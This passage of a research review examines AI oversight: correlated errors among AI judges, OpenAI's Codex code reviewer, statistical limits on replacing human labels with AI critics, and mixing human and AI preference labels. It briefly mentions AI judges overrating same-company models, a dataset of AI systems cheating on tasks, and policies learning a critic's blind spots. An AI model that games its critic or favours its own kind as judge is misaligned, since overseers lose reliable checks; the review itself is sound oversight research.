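Measuring it takes some care, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

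(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes into account the probability that each model gives to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

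Better models may fail on the same questions because they fail only on the hardest ones. Goel and colleagues do not know the main cause, but they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that it is not difficulty.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in which wrong answers models choose. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

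Kim and colleagues also measured how shared mistakes affect an AI that judges other models. The AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

The most recent evidence comes from AI judges choosing the better of two responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. For five much weaker models with downloadable weights, it was 0.20. They convert a correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

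n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 1.4, so a developer who asked all three would get only slightly more independent evidence than by asking one.

Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence but did not always produce better verdicts. Six strong judges and five weak ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better than those three (71.3% against 68.0%). Likewise, a human rater's independent errors help only if the developer can combine the answers without giving the weaker judge too much influence.

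*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the people and the models probably did not forecast the same events.

This trend may be smaller than it appears, because answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make an error. Suppose that two judges are each right 96% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and 4% of the answer key is wrong. Each judge will then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.46, not far from the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for three judges with an average accuracy of 92%.

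They tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly changing up to 10% of the answer key, and the correlation barely moved. But they used weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumber the mistakes in a good answer key. Wrong labels matter more for accurate judges, so some of the apparent convergence may come from better models being marked wrong on the same mislabeled items. This is unlikely to explain all of the convergence, because the three strong judges had a similar correlation of 0.60 on the safety dataset. They were right only 71% of the time there, so the same number of wrong labels would have mattered much less.

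Growing similarity between models doesn't guarantee that people will remain different from them. Goel and colleagues mention earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. None of these studies tracked the overlap between human raters and successive language models, which a developer would need to know.

### The tasks were ones that models find hard

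The opportunity can't be larger than the AI's error rate, so it depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. Shi and colleagues kept a dataset only if a model scored below 70% on it in an initial test. This makes sense for studying how people and AI work together, because there is little to study if the AI is nearly perfect, but it means the 12.7% opportunity overstates what a developer should expect on ordinary tasks.

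They reviewed more than forty possible datasets, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that models already did too well. For example, a model scored 95.8% at detecting hidden backdoors in programs and 96% on a set of examples of AI systems cheating on their tasks. Even a perfect human rater could add only about four points on either.

The May study was less selective, but it also favoured difficult tasks. If Xu and colleagues had kept the simple factual questions in the routing experiment, the opportunity would have fallen from 8.9% to at most 7.8%. Both studies also used smaller models than the best available, and a more accurate AI would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

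Some of the measured opportunity may not be real either. About a third of the questions in the October study came from two datasets that offered a choice between two answers. Unaided groups scored 46% and 47% on the test questions from these datasets, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their corrections were probably lucky guesses. The researchers also accepted answer keys that were at least 90% accurate. If the key is wrong and a rater makes the same mistake, a correct AI answer counts as an error that the rater fixed. Shi and colleagues found one log that was labeled innocent in the key, although it contained the data theft that the AI had reported.

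However, neither study used experts. Xu and colleagues point out that experts could give very different results on the science questions, where online workers often lacked the knowledge they needed. Experts would be right on more of the questions that the AI gets wrong, which would increase the opportunity, and would make fewer mistakes where it is right, which would reduce the risk.

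## Code review at OpenAI when the critic and the author are the same model

Unlike the online workers in those two studies, OpenAI's engineers get an AI critic's comments on code that they are responsible for and can run. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this critic, which is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The same underlying model writes code and, after further training, reviews it. The critic is therefore about as capable as the model that writes the code, and OpenAI expects the two to improve together.

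### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. Most earlier AI reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, as Codex can, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved its results further. By late 2025 Codex was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI, and in October it reviewed more than 100,000 external ones a day.

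A developer can instruct Codex to report everything that might be wrong or only the most certain and serious bugs. OpenAI chose a setting with modestly lower recall and higher precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Its rule is to show the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Trębacz and colleagues do not publish values for these costs, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and checking a comment costs 0.1. A comment about a bug that would cost 4 if missed is worth showing if it has at least a 22% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 1, the comment needs at least a 55% chance. Some comments are not worth showing even when they are correct, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

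When OpenAI trains models to write code, it wants automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it accepts false alarms. For the deployed reviewer, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended.

### What engineers did with the comments

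Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds.

These figures don't measure precision, because an engineer may act on a false claim. Engineers often make the edit with help from Codex, so the same model may write the code, criticise it and revise it. An edit may also fail to fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. After a reviewer points out that it accepts −3, the programmer makes it reject negative numbers, but it still accepts zero. Alenezi also simulated the histories of 441 such complaints. A rule that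 treated a complaint as resolved once the relevant line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. Real programmers may do much better, but the same mistake is possible.

A comment that leads to no edit may still be right. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers on GitHub had marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved. They also read 470 unresolved comments, from Codex and two other AI reviewers, that a developer had replied to. Developers had rejected 67 of these as incorrect but had accepted 114 without marking them as resolved. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, sampled 383 code suggestions from AI reviewers that developers had not adopted. Only 28.7% were incorrect, and for another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem differently.

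Codex's true precision could therefore be well above or below 50%.

The deployment also had no comparison groups, so its results can't show augmentation or complementarity. Testing for augmentation would require engineers to review similar code unaided, and testing for complementarity would require Codex's comments to be applied automatically. Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures, and better code-writing models could have caused the drop.

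### What a human filter is worth

OpenAI uses a rule to decide whether to show a claim to an engineer. A similar calculation can determine whether it is worth having a person check a critic's claims before anyone acts on them, which is mostly what CriticGPT's reviewers did.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a critic makes 100 claims and a person checks them. The person removes 75% of the false claims, which gains 1 point each, but also wrongly removes 5% of the real ones, which loses 4 points each. Subtract another 10 points for the person's time.

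| | 60% of claims are real | 90% of claims are real |
|---|---|---|
| False claims removed | 30 (+30) | 7.5 (+7.5) |
| Real claims dropped | 3 (−12) | 4.5 (−18) |
| Time | −10 | −10 |
| Net value of the filter | +8 | −20.5 |

If p is the critic's precision, the filter's net value is 65 − 95p, so the filter does more harm than good once precision passes about 68%. The person is equally skilled in both columns, but a more precise critic leaves them fewer false claims to remove and more real ones to drop by mistake.

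The loss at 90% precision does not depend much on the person's error rate. If the person never dropped a real claim, the filter would still lose 2.5, because their time costs more than the false claims they remove. If their time were free but they made the same mistakes, it would lose 10.5. The cost of a false claim matters more. If a false claim cost about 3.7, nearly as much as a missed bug, the filter would break even. If it cost only 0.25, as it might in training, the filter would lose 14.5 even at 60% precision.

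The calculation also assumes that the person checks every claim. Suppose that 8 of the 10 false claims in the second column are among the 20 claims to which the critic gives the lowest confidence. Checking only those 20 would take a fifth of the time and remove 6 false claims and 0.6 real ones, for a gain of 1.6. As with the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, this works only if the critic's confidence predicts its mistakes well enough.

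Raters may drop more than 5% of the real claims. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) says that very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, she thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour of digging that it was right. A rater with ten minutes would probably have deleted those comments.

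Benchmark answer keys can also mislabel useful findings as false alarms. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a patch that the benchmark counted as correct. In 18 of them, the reviewer pointed out a real defect that the official fix also had. Only one complaint was about a defect that definitely did not occur. Removing such complaints would look like good filtering but would discard useful findings.

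### Precision can fall as the author improves

The critic's precision depends on how often the code is wrong as well as on the critic's skill, so it may not keep rising until the filter is worthless. Take a critic that flags 90% of defective changes and 5% of good ones. If 30 of every 100 changes are defective, it correctly flags 27 and wrongly flags 3.5, so its precision is 89%. If the policy improves until only 10 are defective, the same critic correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 4.5, so its precision drops to 67%. That is just low enough to make the filter in the invented example worth using again, though it would apply to fewer than half as many claims.

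When both models improve together, precision can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the critic's rate of wrongly flagging good code falls as fast as the author's rate of writing bad code. Current critics differ widely in how often they flag good code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy versions, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

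This may also partly explain why engineers acted on fewer of Codex's comments on Codex-written code. If that code contained fewer bugs, a larger share of the comments would be false alarms even if the reviewer were no worse at reading it.

### Why checking can cost less than writing

Writing a correct change may require exploring many approaches and getting every part right, while a reviewer needs only one failing case to show that a change is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying how many thinking tokens Codex could use to find known bugs in OpenAI's code. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, Codex still found a large share of the serious bugs. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms.

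Giving the reviewer less time to think reduced recall more on Codex-written code than on human-written code. Codex's bugs might be harder for any reviewer to find, or they might be especially hard for Codex because it makes the same mistakes reading code as writing it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no other model or person reviewed the same code.

The test would also miss the worst kind of shared blind spot, because it used only bugs that an earlier OpenAI review model had found and people had confirmed. If the newer model found a bug that the earlier model and the engineers had all missed, the test could not count it as a success.

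A public experiment suggests that reviewing code can be only modestly cheaper than writing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. Self-review cost 64% as much as writing for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude. The reviewer had to return a complete program, so a review that only reported problems would probably cost less.

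### How well models check their own work

The same experiment also tested how much an author gains from an equally capable critic. The reviewers could not run the code, unlike OpenAI's.

| Author | Correct without review | After reviewing itself | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When reviewing its own code, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failed programs and broke 6 that had worked, while Claude fixed 3 and broke 3. Review by an equally capable critic can therefore help a lot or not at all. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing, since it took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5, the weaker model, reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that had worked and fixed only 3 that had failed.

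Some of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from having a second try. Nobody tested how often it would have succeeded by starting again without seeing its first program.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. It also reports that as models get stronger, they become less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those of other model families.

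Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 mostly older models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, then judge whether their own conversions behaved the same way as the originals. In Python 2, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, but in Python 3 it gives 2.5. The models approved 31.7% of the 262 conversions that had changed a program's behaviour in subtle ways like this. The rate ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for one, which sometimes explained the difference in division correctly and then concluded that nothing had changed. The study did not have models judge each other's conversions, so some of these errors might have fooled a different model too.

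*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a review by another company's model catches more errors than a second review by the same model. Song planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's original output.

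### Bugs that only people find

The filter calculation leaves out anything the person adds. At 90% precision, the filter's loss of 20.5 would become a gain if the person also found six bugs the critic had missed, each worth 4. CriticGPT's reviewers rarely added anything. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that such additions will become rarer while a human review costs as much as before. He concludes that AI should replace human review for routine changes, but concedes that a model family may have the same blind spots when it reviews code as when it writes it. The paper presents no new data.

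Human reviewers still raise many concerns that AI reviewers miss, at least about the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files and that the researchers had checked. Three AI reviewers then examined the same changes with access to the full repository. Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2%, and OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, 3.9%. Together, the three raised only 6.9%.

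People often pointed out that something was missing, or asked whether a rule should exist. Judging these comments requires knowing what the project's developers want, which may not be written in the repository. Tests can't settle them either, so being able to run code helps much less here than with ordinary bugs.

The comparison is one-sided because the answer key contains only concerns that people raised. Codex's very low score may also partly reflect OpenAI's preference for precision, since about a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals. Among 139 AI-written pull requests that both people and AI had reviewed in practice, 78% had at least one substantive concern that a person raised and the AI missed. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the AI raised one that people missed.

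*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared suggestions from human reviewers and ChatGPT on the same pull requests, which contained ordinary code. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. Human and AI review could therefore complement each other, but someone would still have had to sort the meaningful issues from the other 60%.

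A person can add to a review only if they read the code, and many AI-written changes may get no human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of the pull requests written by AI agents in a set of popular repositories had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without commenting. AI reviewers do not seem to solve this by freeing up people's time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey with 2,590 responses at a large software company, in which developers who used AI review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. One of the strategies they found most useful was to save human attention for the most important concerns, such as a change's design and purpose.

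## How many human labels a critic can replace

A rater who cannot improve on a critic's individual verdicts may still be able to measure how far off those verdicts are on average. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers are right. A critic can mark a million answers but makes mistakes. People can mark only a thousand, but assume for now that their labels are always correct. The developer can use those labels to estimate the critic's bias and remove it from the overall score.

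This saves human labels, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased correction can save more than half of them if the critic is no more accurate than the policy.

### Why more verdicts don't remove the bias

Suppose a policy answers correctly 80% of the time, and a critic gives the correct verdict on 95% of both right and wrong answers. The critic approves 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, or 77% of all answers. Having the critic mark more answers makes this estimate of the policy's accuracy more precise, but it stays three points too low.

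Bias can reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose the critic's own answers to a set of two-choice questions serve as the answer key, and every policy correctly answers all the questions the critic does, plus some others. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and counts as an error, so the best policy gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models using answers from Llama-3 70B, which was right on 79% of MMLU questions. The resulting ranking was badly out of order.

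Checking that a critic usually agrees with people is not enough to prevent false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) describes a critic with "substantial agreement" with human raters that produced a highly statistically significant difference where none existed.

### Correcting the critic's average

The standard correction is called prediction-powered inference. Let s be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the critic's verdict, also 1 or 0. The critic marks N answers that no person has seen, and both the critic and a person mark another n. The estimate of the policy's accuracy is

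(average of v on the N answers) + (average of s − v on the n answers)

The second average measures the critic's bias, and adding it makes the estimate right on average. The estimate's variance, which measures how much it would fluctuate from one sample to another, is

Var(v)/N + Var(s − v)/n

More critic verdicts can shrink the first term almost to zero, but only more human labels shrink the second. Human labels alone would give a variance of Var(s)/n, so the correction helps only if s − v varies less than s.

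A mediocre critic may not replace any human labels. If it judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly, Var(s − v) is 0.186 for the policy above, while Var(s) is 0.16, so the developer would do better to ignore the critic.

A refined version avoids this by giving the critic less weight:

(average of s on the n answers) + λ × (average of v on the N answers − average of v on the n answers)

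The bracket compares the critic's approval rate on the labelled sample with its rate on the much larger one. Suppose people mark 78% of the labelled answers as correct, and the critic approves 66% of those answers but 68% of the large sample. The labelled answers were probably a little harder than usual, so the estimate should go up. Multiplying the two-point gap by 0.44, the best λ for this critic, raises the estimate from 78% to 78.9%.

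With unlimited verdicts and the best λ, the variance becomes

(1 − r²) × Var(s)/n

where r is the correlation between verdict and truth. Each human label then does the work of 1/(1 − r²) labels. Equivalently, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts it, the number of labels needed falls by about r² × 100%. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can beat this one if the critic gives yes-or-no verdicts and the developer picks the answers to label at random.

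### What 1,000 labels are worth

Let b be the policy's accuracy, p the share of right answers that the critic approves and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The critic's overall approval rate is a = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), and

r² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (a(1 − a))

For a policy that is right 80% of the time, a critic with p and q both at 80% has an r² of about 0.26, so 1,000 human labels count as about 1,360. With p and q both at 95%, r² is about 0.73 and 1,000 labels count as about 3,730. The table shows the same calculation for better policies.

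| Policy's accuracy | 1,000 labels with the 80% critic | 1,000 labels with the 95% critic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,360 | 3,730 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 2,530 |
| 95% | 1,110 | 1,810 |
| 98% | 1,040 | 1,330 |

As the policy improves, the same critic replaces fewer labels because a larger share of its rejections are false alarms, as in code review. With individual verdicts, by contrast, better AI left people with less to add.

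A developer may still need fewer labels in total, because a score near 100% varies less from sample to sample. Without a critic, measuring accuracy to within two points takes about 1,540 labels if the policy is right 80% of the time, but only about 190 if it is right 98% of the time. However, a two-point margin is coarse for a policy with a 2% error rate.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The theorem's condition is

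0.5 ≤ AG(m) ≤ b(m)

where b(m) is the true score of the evaluated model m, and AG(m), the agreement rate, is the probability that the critic's verdict on m matches the truth. On two-choice questions, AG(m) is simply the critic's own accuracy at answering them, so the condition means that the critic does better than a coin flip but no better than the policy. Under this condition r² is at most 0.5, and the gain factor 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2.

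Dorner and colleagues prove this by maximising r² with calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same limit. Imagine guessing whether an answer is right after seeing only the critic's verdict. There are four possible strategies:

- Always guess "right", which fails on a share 1 − b of the answers.
- Follow the critic, which fails on 1 − AG. This is at least 1 − b, because AG is at most b.
- Do the opposite of what the critic says, which fails on AG. This is at least 0.5, and so at least 1 − b.
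- Always guess "wrong", which fails on b, again at least 1 − b.

So no strategy fails on less than 1 − b of the answers.

Now let t be the probability that an answer is right, given the critic's verdict on it. The best guess fails with probability t or 1 − t, whichever is smaller, and this averages at least 1 − b. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the verdict is t(1 − t). This is always at least half the smaller of t and 1 − t, because the larger one is at least a half. The remaining uncertainty therefore averages at least (1 − b)/2. Without the verdict it was b(1 − b), and 1 − r² is the ratio of the two, so

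1 − r² ≥ 1/(2b)

The gain factor is therefore at most 2b, which is always less than 2. For the policy that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6, and the 80% critic achieves 1.36. The 95% critic exceeds the limit because the theorem doesn't cover critics whose agreement rate is higher than the policy's score.

A critic that meets the condition is rather weak. A person who approved every answer without reading it would be right about a share b of the answers, which is at least as often as such a critic. Real critics may do better where an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as OpenAI's code reviewer suggests, and Dorner and colleagues accept that a critic could replace more human labels there.

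The theorem also extends to better critics. If the critic makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, the gain is at most 2/ε. A critic must therefore make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the policy to replace nine in ten human labels. If the policy's error rate halves, the critic's must also halve to keep the same limit.

### How large the savings are in practice

Dorner and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024. They scored the models on MMLU with the real answer key and again with each critic's answers as the key, then used the correlation between the two sets of scores to calculate the largest possible gain. It stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, which was much weaker. The gain did not reach two when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B, although the theorem would have allowed it.

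On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 each chose the better of two chatbot responses. Adding GPT-4's choices to the experts' increased the effective number of expert labels by a factor close to two for some of the six models tested, but the factor never reached two.

Letting the critic express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama-3.1-405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right, the gain rose slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the critic. The gain remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the critic.

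The researchers also split MMLU into its 57 subjects, because a critic that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some of them. The gain was below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model, and exceeded two in only six subjects when the Claude model judged GPT-4.

The MMLU tests probably understate what a critic can do, because the critic had to answer each question itself. It never saw the policy's reasoning, so it couldn't look for mistakes in it.

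Human preferences are harder to predict than exam answers, and a critic may replace very few human preference labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that, on 5,360 comparisons, the refined correction was only marginally better than using human labels alone, because the AI's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A version that first identified the comparisons on which the AI and people were likely to agree did significantly better.

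Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tried seven critics on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. None, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

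The Arena result is disappointing partly because the correction method divides by p + q − 1, which magnifies sampling noise. With the 80% critic from the table, the method would need about 2.8 times as many labels as using human labels alone. However, it stays accurate when the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the new data, a difference that would bias prediction-powered inference.

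Measuring a critic's error rates once and reusing them for every new policy can fail, because the rates can differ between policies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that on biology questions, one critic had a p + q − 1 of 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3, where 0 is no better than chance. Using one correction for both models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better, as happened in this test. A developer therefore needs at least some new human labels for each policy to check whether the critic's error rates have changed.

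Arawjo suggests that a critic is worth using for this purpose only if its r² is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use if its r² is below 0.2. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, a critic that meets the theorem's condition can't have an r² above 0.375.

### When the human labels are wrong too

The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct. With ordinary raters, the correction moves the estimate towards the share of answers that raters approve, which may differ from the share that are right.

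Suppose raters approve 95% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones. If a policy is right 80% of the time, they will approve 84% of its answers. The 95% critic, uncorrected, approves 77%. Correcting the critic's estimate with an unlimited number of these human labels would move it from three points too low to four points too high. Real raters can miss far more errors than this, as Cecil and Freedman's annotators did.

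Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies when crowdworkers' labels stand in for more reliable ones. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the policy, even unlimited crowdworker labels can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep paying for labels from people who can establish the truth, such as experts with enough time and the right tools, but not a reason to keep raters who are less accurate than the critic.

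### Mixing human and AI labels in training

The limit of two applies to measuring a policy's average score. Training is a different problem, because a reward model has to learn which of two particular answers is better. Developers can also choose which comparisons people label, instead of picking them at random as the theorem assumes.

Adding human data indiscriminately may achieve little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on human data, AI-generated data or both. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while an AI-generated one costs one or two cents, including the cost of writing the conversation. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

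AI data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data overtook AI data on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000, and it never did so on summarising. Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures of the two, which usually did worse than the better source alone. With Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, for instance, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and AI data alone 72%. An AI judge might favour models trained on AI preferences, though in a small check it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

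In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead tried to direct human effort to the AI's mistakes. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for comparisons where the reward model disagreed with the labels it had learnt from. The idea is that the AI labels easy cases correctly, so the reward model learns the right patterns from them and disagrees with many of the wrong labels.

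People relabelled comparisons from this suspicious region, except those with the most extreme disagreements, whose labels the method reversed automatically. The next reward model learnt from the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and from the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model labelled the whole dataset.

This method resembles the routing at Google DeepMind, but here each human label also changes how the reward model judges similar comparisons. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

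They also trained a policy with each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the same model before this training.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF, labelled by GPT-4o | TL;DR, labelled by GPT-4o | TL;DR, labelled by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
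| AI, plus 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels did better than the same number of random ones in every column, which is good evidence that targeting works. The method also needed human labels, since accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at about 75% without them. It also stayed there when the researchers used human labels but neither repeated them nor filtered out doubtful AI labels.

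The result that training with 6–7% of the human labels worked better than training with all of them calls for more caution. The final reward model smooths out inconsistent labels, while the all-human policy learnt from the raw labels. It would have been fairer to train a reward model on all the human labels and use it to relabel the data in the same way.

The labels may also have been unusually consistent. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between people for the helpfulness data in the original HH dataset. At that rate, even a perfect model of the majority view would match a single rater's labels at most about 75% of the time. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' final reward model reached 91.8%, which suggests their labels were much more consistent than ordinary ratings. Less consistent raters would probably correct fewer of the AI's mistakes and introduce more of their own.

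In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) later studied whose preferences to ask about. They had a small model predict which answer each of many simulated users would prefer, and used three other models to estimate which predictions were most likely to be wrong. They then replaced those predictions with the users' true preferences. The method gave extra weight to a priority group and to users whose preferences the small model predicted badly. The rest of the training data kept its AI labels. Miranda and colleagues had also combined the two kinds of label in 2025.

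With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policy recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between using only AI labels and using only true ones. True labels for a random fifth of comparisons would correct only about a fifth of the AI's mistakes. But the preferences were synthetic, so the experiment did not test human raters. A developer with access to the three other models could also have used them to label the data.

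The experiment by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also gives weak evidence that human labels add less as the AI labeller improves. On TL;DR, targeted human labels raised the policy's win rate by 6.0 points when GPT-4o mini had done the initial labelling, but by only 3.1 points with the stronger GPT-4o. The final win rates with the two labellers were almost identical. Two labellers on one dataset are too few to establish a trend.

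## Reasons for keeping human raters that accuracy does not capture

So far, we have used an answer key to decide who was right, and treated a rater as worth paying only if their verdicts improved on the critic's. But on some questions, people are the source of the answer key. On others, a critic that does well on today's outputs may do badly on those the model produces after further training, or may have faults that its average accuracy hides. Somebody also has to check the critic for these problems. These are separate reasons to keep people involved, and they support giving people different jobs.

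### People's preferences as the answer key

Unlike whether a program works, whether a reply is too blunt depends on the person reading it. On questions like this, the right verdict is whatever the people concerned would say. An AI critic can only predict their verdict, so it can't be more accurate than they are.

That holds for the people concerned, but a rater is rarely the user who asked the question. A contractor who picks between two replies in half a minute might also choose differently after more thought. A critic's predictions might match what users would want on reflection better than a hurried contractor's choices do.

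*EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executive decisions, seems to support this objection. In it, an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other.

An AI judge can correlate with human evaluators better than they correlate with each other just by capturing the view they share. Suppose each evaluator's score is a shared view plus a personal deviation, and two evaluators' scores correlate at 0.36. Each evaluator's scores then correlate with the shared view at √0.36, or 0.6. A judge that captured only the shared view would also correlate with each evaluator at 0.6, without capturing how any of them differs from the average. *EuroExec* adds that the AI judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which inflated the correlation, and that its scores lost the diversity of human opinion. That loss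 matters a lot to a developer whose users disagree, but little to one who wants to suit the average user.

AI judges can also misjudge things that most people agree on. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that leading models were poor at judging how human or empathetic a reply was, even in cases that people found trivial. The researchers had collected some of those cases because models got them wrong, but the models also did poorly on the standard test set. Newer or specially trained critics may do better.

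This argument supports item-by-item rating if the raters are users, or people like them, and have time to think. It also supports having people write the standards a critic applies, such as how blunt a reply may be. It does not support letting a contractor overrule a critic about whether a program runs.

### A policy trained against a critic can learn its blind spots

Developers usually measure a critic's accuracy on ordinary outputs. Training can make that figure out of date, for the following reasons:

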